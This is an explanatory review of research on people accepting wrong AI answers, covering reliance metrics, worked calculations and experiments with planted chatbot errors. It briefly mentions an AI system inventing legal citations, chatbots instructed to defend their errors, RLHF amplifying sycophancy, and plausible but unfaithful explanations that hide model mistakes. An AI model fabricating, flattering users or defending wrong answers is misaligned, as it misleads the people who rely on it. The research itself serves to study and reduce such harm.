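# Overreliance on AI output: why people accept wrong answers, and how evaluators judge AI-written work

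## What is overreliance, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied the same behaviour in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed. Research on it has grown since people began asking legal, medical and personal questions of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Researchers also study the people who grade AI output, because a grader who passes a wrong answer makes much the same mistake as a user who accepts one.

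A well-known example of overreliance is *Mata v. Avianca*, a United States federal case in which attorneys submitted judicial authorities that an AI system had made up, and the court sanctioned them (Biswas and Lin, 2026, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brief cited six cases that did not exist. The example is unusually clear because the attorneys had the training to look the cases up, and nobody could dispute that citing a nonexistent case is an error.

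### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its output. People often rely on a system more or less than they trust it. Someone may distrust a system but follow it because a deadline leaves no choice, or think highly of it but overrule it on a particular point. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that questionnaires about trust do not reveal whether people rely on the right outputs. To measure that, researchers have to observe which outputs people accept and know which ones were correct.

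| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. A user who accepts 16 of 20 wrong answers has an overreliance rate of 80%, regardless of how many right answers they also received.

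Filling in the table requires a judgment of correctness from outside the group being tested, which researchers call a gold label. Gold labels can become outdated, even for simple factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked participants which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but Guyana has since overtaken it, according to a footnote in the paper.

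### From cockpits to chatbots

The idea of overreliance comes from aviation and process control, where machines took over routine work and people supervised them. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied when operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant left it on automatic and when they took manual control. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking out and weighing evidence oneself. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a warning display shows a fire that no other instrument indicates. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley published a typology that, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, treats misuse (overreliance) and disuse (underreliance) as opposite failures. Overreliance is a behaviour, and automation bias is one of its possible causes.

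Experiments on AI advice multiplied around 2020. Most used systems that predict a single label, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant or whether a defendant will be rearrested. Participants could accept or reject the label. Language models do not fit this design well. Their answers are open-ended, so an answer can be partly right, and a user can keep only part of it. The models also give fluent reasons whether or not the answer is correct. And they have no fixed task, so the same chatbot can answer a question about a drug dose and give advice about a marriage, where there is no reference answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user relied on a model if they found its argument convincing but decided against its recommendation. For open-ended work, they suggest measuring how much of the model's text the user keeps in the final draft and whether the user opened any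 sources.

Records of real conversations are of limited use for measuring overreliance. Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify 368,644 replies in which a user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The other 71.3% is not a rate of reliance or overreliance, because a transcript does not show whether the user looked something up in another window or which claims were right. For this reason, experiments have mostly used questions with one correct answer.

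### What researchers count

The simplest measure of overreliance is how often people accept wrong outputs, and researchers can obtain it by doing little more than planting errors. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, randomly arranged, and had to confirm which option the chatbot had picked. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. A participant who chose the mosquito accepted a wrong output, though some participants might have chosen it without the chatbot.

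To remove that doubt, many researchers record an answer before the advice and another after it. The switch fraction, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it, is the number of times a person changed to the system's answer, divided by the number of times the two disagreed at the start. Correctness enters through two further ratios, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
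- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Whether a case counts as overreliance depends on the measure. If someone gives a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same one, and keeps it, the traditional classification that Raees and Papangelis describe counts this as overreliance. The two ratios exclude it because the advice didn't change the answer. Of the 22 studies in their review, 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure and 10 reported relative AI reliance, one of the two ratios, so two papers can publish "reliance" figures that describe different events.

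When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses 100, reads a recommendation of 200 and settles on 140, their weight of advice is 0.4. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The formula doesn't account for whether the advice was closer to the truth than the first guess, so neither average is good or bad in itself.

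There is a deeper difficulty with acceptance rates. They mix a person's discrimination, meaning the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, with a general readiness to accept. Someone who accepts 95% of everything has a dreadful overreliance rate and an excellent underreliance rate, and has told nothing apart. The simplest remedy is subtraction: the acceptance rate on right outputs minus the acceptance rate on wrong ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, do it more formally with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists also use to study perception. Write H for the rate at which people follow right advice and F for the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Then

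d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The first number, d′, measures discrimination and is zero for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. The second, c, measures the general leaning: negative for people inclined to accept, positive for people inclined to refuse.

A score that counts both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice will rise with any general increase in acceptance, as long as most of the advice is right, even if people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably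 between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as improved discrimination.

### Whose answer comes first

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, and 4 showed the AI's answer from the start. These add up to more than 22 because some papers contain several experiments. The first setup is called the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, then read the AI's prediction with its explanation and predicted again.

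Unless people answer once before seeing the AI's advice, a researcher cannot tell whether the advice influenced them or they would have agreed with it anyway. But asking for that first answer changes the situation being studied, because people have then already thought about the problem and have a position to defend. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiology participants who made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice with participants who saw the advice from the start. Those who had to decide first found the advice less useful, though they did not take longer.

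Berger and colleagues pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, and found that people tend to keep their first answer. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, while people whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI gave a wrong one. By these figures, underreliance is the larger failure. Ordinary chatbot use is probably different, because people who ask a language model a question often read its answer before forming their own. Experiments that require a first answer may well underestimate overreliance in that situation.

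### A worked example

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 74 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but they are similar to results from experiments on "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer uncritically.

Overreliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Underreliance is 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. The user accepts 92.5% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so discrimination is 12.5 percentage points. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 0.6 and c is about −1.1, which indicates weak discrimination and a strong leaning towards acceptance. The same formulas applied to the pooled acceptance rates from Berger and colleagues (34% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones) give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. Discrimination is also poor there, but the leaning is towards rejection. The comparison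 is rough because their rates cover only cases of disagreement.

An overreliance rate of 80% sounds like a disaster. To see whether it is one, follow the answers through to the end. The 74 right answers that the user accepted stay right and the 16 wrong ones stay wrong. That leaves 10 rejected answers, which the user replaces. If the user, working unaided, is right 46% of the time on any question, the replacements add 4.6 right answers on average:

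74 + (0.46 × 10) = 78.6

This user, with an overreliance rate of 80%, has a final accuracy of about 78.6%. That is far better than the 46% they would have scored working alone, but slightly worse than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave.

The small loss comes from the rejections. The user's own replacement is right 46% of the time, so rejecting an answer improves the expected result only when that answer is more than 54% likely to be wrong. Of the 10 answers this user rejected, 4 were wrong. Rejecting more answers would have increased the loss if the same share of them had been wrong.

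Now give the same pattern of acceptance to a specialist who is right 90% of the time unaided.

| Final accuracy | User right 46% of the time alone | Specialist right 90% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 46% | 90% |
| Accepting every answer | 80% | 80% |
| Accepting 74 right and 16 wrong | 78.6% | 83% |
| Accepting only the right answers | 89.2% | 98% |

Both people have an overreliance rate of 80%, but the first gains more than 32 points over working alone, while the specialist loses 7. Accepting the AI's answers often can be sensible for someone who would do poorly alone, so the harm in an overreliance rate depends on what the person would have done without the AI. The bottom row shows that both people would gain a great deal from being better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

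Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) address the same puzzle in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they accept its advice too rarely. But when individual cases are counted, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong answers, which suggests that they accept it too often. The paper defines a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree, and compares it with the level of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. It divides the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it about the right number of times but on the wrong occasions.

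Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on AI by whether its answer turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, but the usual definition calls this reliance inappropriate on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

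This is a sound standard for a user's policy if the user can estimate the two accuracies reasonably well. But someone who never checks the AI's output can meet it, even though a person who accepts everything can never do better than the AI or catch its mistakes. The calculations above also treat all errors as equally serious and ignore the time and effort that checking takes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one invented case did more damage than any number of sound citations could make up for. When someone's job is to catch errors, the most important measure is still the share of wrong outputs they accept.

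### Human grades and training

A human grader reads an output and gives it a score or a pass. Catching errors is a large part of the job, so passing a wrong output is the grader's equivalent of overreliance. Developers often ask instead for a preference comparison, in which the grader picks the better of two outputs. This is quicker and needs no agreed scale. Developers use these judgements to rank models and also to train them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to many comparisons. This second model gives each output a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts which output people will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. None of these steps requires a gold label, so if graders go by how an answer sounds instead of checking its claims, training favours answers that sound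 right. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that RLHF can amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

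## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI?

In laboratory experiments, people who ask a chatbot a question and get a wrong answer usually accept it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, they did so about 80% of the time. In a series of experiments with film trivia, people who could consult a chatbot almost stopped saying they didn't know. Both results need careful reading, because the researchers chose which wrong answers people saw and people get many such questions wrong without help.

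### The puzzle experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

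In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) built into the page. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their average self-rated confidence was also higher, at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Participants who happened to face more wrong answers were not measurably less confident than the others.

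Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who enjoy effortful thinking or who scored well on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so.

Shaw and Nave also give a lower figure, 73.2%, for how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it. This figure pools all three experiments, including conditions with a time limit or payment for correct answers. The 79.8% comes from the first experiment alone, which had neither. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

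The paper calls following a wrong answer "cognitive surrender" and proposes a theory of AI as a third system of thought to explain it. But the count includes everyone who ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer, so it doesn't distinguish people who copied the answer without thinking from people who worked through the puzzle and made the usual mistake.

### How much harm the wrong answers did

The chatbot caused far fewer errors than the 79.8% acceptance rate suggests. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and the planted answer was the mistake that the puzzles are designed to provoke. Someone who thinks "10 cents", gets the same answer from the chatbot and writes it down has accepted a wrong output, but would have been wrong without it.

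Participants also chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly about puzzles they were stuck on, and the people who asked most may have been weaker at puzzles. The 79.8% covers only the cases in which someone asked, so it can't be compared directly with the error rate of people working alone.

Random assignment allows a fairer estimate. Over all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, whether or not anyone consulted it, accuracy was lower than in the group working alone by

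45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 percentage points

People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it made no difference to the rest, the whole loss falls on the consulted ones:

14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

For every 100 wrong AI answers people saw, they accepted about 80 and gave about 27 fewer right answers than they would have alone. In most cases where they accepted a wrong answer, they would have been wrong without the AI too.

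The assumption behind the second figure is reasonable but unproven. Having a chatbot available might change how hard people try even when they don't use it. The time-pressure experiment gives the assumption some support, because participants who used the chatbot once or never scored about as well as people do without one.

The same calculation for right answers gives a gain of 25.2 points across all puzzles, or about 46 points across those where people consulted the chatbot. This gain is larger than the loss from wrong answers, so people scored higher with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time (roughly 51% on average) than they did alone (45.8%). If people kept following it at the same rates, they would have broken even with a chatbot that was right on only about 36% of the puzzles. That threshold is low because people do badly on these puzzles without help.

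### Time pressure

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which they solved alone as a baseline. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no limit. The time limit lowered accuracy on the baseline puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%.

In a direct comparison, participants did not accept more wrong answers under a time limit. They followed 74.6% of the wrong answers they consulted without a limit and 72.3% with one. The rate at which they followed right answers fell more, from 80.3% to 67.4%. The researchers scored running out of time as a wrong answer, which may account for part of that fall.

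The pooled analysis of all three experiments seems to point the other way. Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to successful correction, in which the person rejected the wrong answer and also solved the puzzle. The estimate is very imprecise, though (an odds ratio of 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88). Under time pressure, the share of successful corrections fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. Most of that drop came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but couldn't find the right one in time, a group whose share rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. There is therefore only weak evidence that time pressure makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but better evidence that it makes them worse at replacing one.

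The time limit lowered accuracy by a similar amount whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Without the limit, participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice scored 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With the limit, they scored 71.3% and 12.1%, so the gap stayed between 59 and 60 points.

### Paying people to be right

The third experiment (450 people, online) tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others had neither the payment nor the feedback.

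Rejection of wrong advice more than doubled, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People did not simply become more suspicious, because they also followed right advice slightly more often. The follow rates from all three experiments, for puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, make the contrast plain:

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
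| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

Payment and feedback raised d′, which measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, from about 0.3 to about 1.2. In most of the other conditions, people could barely tell the two apart.

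Even with payment and feedback, participants still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Payment and feedback raised accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, but they also raised it from 42.4% to 64.2% on the puzzle people solved without the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the ordinary condition and about 19 points with payment and feedback. These two losses are too imprecise to rank because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. But there is no sign here that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers, even though people rejected far more of them. People became better at the puzzles generally, so there were more puzzles they could have solved alone but got wrong after bad advice.

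The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. The feedback alone could have taught participants that this chatbot was unreliable. Outside a laboratory, people seldom learn within seconds whether an answer was right.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who aren't sure of an answer can decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made this the main outcome of five experiments with 3,132 people. Shaw and Nave did not measure it.

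The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. They expected online text to contain few such details, so a language model would tend to invent them. Participants could skip any question. They skipped 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask a chatbot. The live chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies. Participants then skipped 44% without AI and 3% when they could ask the chatbot.

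The other three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining to answer. The first of the three also asked for confidence ratings. The second dropped the ratings and reminded people of the payment rule at every question. In the third, the chatbot's answer appeared whether or not the participant wanted it.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
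|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| With payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people who had AI were right about a third as often as people who didn't (9.2% against 27.5%, pooled). Their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, against 29.6 for people without AI. In the last experiment, nobody chose when to see advice. A wrong answer that appeared on the page lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so the loss can't come from weaker participants asking for advice more often.

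Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked the chatbot slightly less often where asking was optional (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in one experiment, 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another), and the accuracy of those with AI rose in all three experiments. But people still answered questions they would have done better to skip. Under the payment rule, the results with reminders imply an average loss over the six questions of about 3 cents for people without AI and about 36 cents for people with it, which they could have avoided by skipping every question.

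Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the prediction. With reminders, for example, money raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. They conclude that AI and money act largely independently. This is true in percentage points, but in relative terms money had a larger effect with AI, where the rate of declining more than quadrupled from a very low base, than without AI, where it rose by just over a quarter.

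The researchers deliberately used a model that got these questions wrong almost every time, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, so the experiments do not estimate how badly people fare with a good chatbot. They wanted a case in which it was unwise to follow the AI's advice, since following a reliable adviser is sensible. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others.

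Some of the weak model's stored replies were right. It answered that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green and that the *Beckham* team wears white with dark blue trim, and the paper's answer key accepts "green" and "white". A participant who copied every stored reply could therefore have scored about 11%. People with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, so they may have come up with almost no right answers themselves.

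Part of the fall in declining may also reflect low effort rather than a change in how sure people need to be before they answer. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, along with "I don't know". Some participants in a short, low-paid online survey will skip a hard question because they can't be bothered, and a ready-made answer gives them something to type. Low effort wouldn't explain the jump in confidence, though.

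### Errors in longer pieces of work

Unlike a puzzle or trivia question, which has one answer to accept or reject, a summary or travel plan can contain a wrong claim that goes unnoticed among many right ones. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in tasks of this kind and recorded how 77 people from two universities worked. Participants ranked survival equipment for the moon or the desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The chatbot's summary material contained 11 errors and its travel advice 20, including false admission prices and attractions that aren't in the city. For these two tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text.

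The study examined what people do while they are overrelying on AI. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find recurring sequences. When planning a trip, heavy reliers pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unchanged. Light reliers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to read through the task before turning to the chatbot. When editing an article summary, light reliers changed particular words and phrases, while heavy reliers moved large blocks of text. In the ranking task, heavy reliers went back to the chatbot for one item after another, while light reliers read its answer and then finished the ranking on their own.

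Nine participants in a high-overreliance group paused, apparently in doubt, and then questioned the chatbot. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, and these participants tended to accept them. One said of the disagreement that "it convinced me". So people can notice that something is wrong and still accept it if they raise their doubts only with the chatbot that made the error.

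These patterns are better treated as leads for further work than as established signs of overreliance. Liu and colleagues found them by searching a small dataset, most appeared in only one of the three tasks, and they report having too little data to build a predictive model. Fast pasting might also be a response to the 15-minute limit. The score has a weakness too, because someone who writes a very short itinerary will keep few of the planted errors even without noticing any.

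### Why chat logs cannot supply the rate

Records of real conversations would avoid the artificial setting, but no outputs in the logs that Biswas and Lin analysed are known to be wrong. The logs therefore can't be used to calculate an overreliance rate, which is the share of known wrong outputs that people accept. The paper labels 71.3% of the replies "accepting", which means only that the user carried on without a visible question or objection.

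The analysis also leaves out answers the user did not reply to. This excludes the last answer in many conversations, which may well be the one the user acted on. A user who visibly challenged an answer did not necessarily reject it, as in the argument about the air on the moon.

In the logs, users questioned the AI much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the AI in about 71% or more of those exchanges. Such conversations were more common when the user had opened with a request for technical help (14.0%) than with a writing task (5.2%). One plausible reason is that users soon notice when code or a repair fails, but may not notice a false sentence in an essay. An average over all users and tasks would hide these differences.

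### What planted errors leave out

When researchers plant errors, they know which answers are wrong and can assign them at random, which they can't do with logs. But the chatbots in these experiments were unusually unreliable. They were wrong about half the time in the puzzle experiments and almost always in the film experiments. Participants had no warning of this and, except in the condition with feedback, no direct way of finding out. Many had probably used chatbots that were usually right on simple questions, so accepting the answer could be reasonable from their position. Fok and Weld propose that reliance is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, some of this acceptance would not count as a failure.

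It isn't clear which way this biases the results. People might be more guarded with a chatbot they had seen make mistakes. But an adviser that is right 95% of the time gives people little practice in catching errors, so they might accept its wrong answers even more readily than these participants did. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

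Researchers choose plausible errors for these studies, while a real model's mistakes range from undetectable to absurd. Liu and colleagues had their chatbot stand by its errors when questioned, but a real chatbot might back down when a user objects. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, so they could check the chatbot only by solving the puzzle themselves. In ordinary life people can search the web or ask a colleague, and they have more to lose than a few cents. The 80% figure is best read as the acceptance rate for a plausible error when checking is hard and little depends on the answer.

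### Do people follow wrong human advice as readily?

These results don't show that people accept wrong answers more readily from AI than from other people, because neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues gave a comparison group the same wrong answers from a human adviser. A confident friend who explained why the ball costs 10 cents might persuade just as many people.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the deference they found is unusual. They cite a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal, according to which people typically give others' advice too little weight and move only about a third of the way towards it. But people can move part of the way only if they already have an answer, and participants in the film experiments did not have to commit to one before they saw the chatbot's. People who commit first resist AI advice too. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues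 pooled, people who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one only 34% of the time. The order in which people saw the advice and gave their answers may therefore explain much of the difference between how they respond to advice from humans and from chatbots.

Direct comparisons don't clearly show whether people rely more on advice from AI or from other people. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, people gave almost the same weight to advice from a personal AI (0.41) as to advice from a human expert (0.44), although those averages combine good and bad advice. Shaw and Nave cite two older findings that suggest opposite tendencies. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement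 to a person's in structured tasks.

The two findings are compatible if people's willingness to accept advice depends on whether they have seen the adviser fail. The puzzle experiments fit this explanation, since participants rejected wrong answers far more often once they had payment and immediate feedback. But both findings predate today's chatbots, which can produce fluent explanations and respond to objections. To isolate the effect of the adviser, an experiment would have to show everyone the same wrong answers in the same words, before they had formed their own, and vary only whether the answers appeared to come from a person or a machine.

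## What in an answer makes people believe it?

People find an answer more convincing when it is longer, includes an explanation or links to sources, even if it is wrong. Researchers have shown this by changing one feature of an answer at a time and measuring how readers respond. They also found that a few features help people tell right answers from wrong ones, including links that people open and expressions of doubt in the right places.

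### Length and the reader's confidence

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how confident the model is in an answer. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with readers' confidence in the same answers.

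Some of the researchers' questions were multiple-choice, on subjects from high-school physics to professional exams. For these, they recorded the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia questions with short answers, they showed a version of GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". Then 301 participants each read 40 questions with the model's explanations of its answers, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

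The first comparison concerns calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

If readers judge a group of answers to be 90% likely to be right on average, and 60% of them are right, the readers' calibration error for that group is 30 points. Readers' calibration error was larger than the model's own for all three models, and Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' error was about 29 points. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from readers overestimating the model's accuracy.

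The second comparison measures discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while readers' confidence scored 59% or 60%. The models' internal probabilities contained a fairly good signal of which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers.

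The overestimate comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%. A reader who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would overestimate its accuracy on these. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the discrimination gap, because someone who overrates every answer by the same amount can still rank them correctly.

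To test the effect of length, the researchers gave another set of participants answers with long explanations, short explanations or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Replies without an explanation had about 9 words and gave only the answer and how sure the model supposedly was. Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

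Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. Longer explanations also tend to contain more reasons, so readers may have been responding to the apparent amount of argument rather than the number of words. Most readers lacked the specialist knowledge to judge whether the reasons were good.

### Explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect people's reliance on a language model's answers. In its main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional chatbot answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants didn't learn whether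 they had been right.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible.

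An explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over answers with and without links. It also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, but only 28% if there was.

A language model's explanation is usually an argument for its answer, and may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. To create explanations for Theta's wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how closely it reflects what the model did). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people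 unjustified confidence and hide the model's mistakes.

Explanations can still be useful when the model is right. Yazan and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Si and colleagues in which people checked factual claims. People with ChatGPT's help worked faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and were about equally accurate, but ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate on the claims it got wrong. The study had only 16 participants in each condition, but the larger experiment with Theta found the same pattern.

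Asking the chatbot for more explanation may not solve the problem. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why the answer might be wrong. People kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had given them more information or repeated its answer.

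### Links to sources

In the experiment with Theta, links had a different effect from explanations. On average, links raised acceptance of right answers by about 4 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 8. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate, so someone who opened a link under a wrong answer had a good chance of finding evidence against it.

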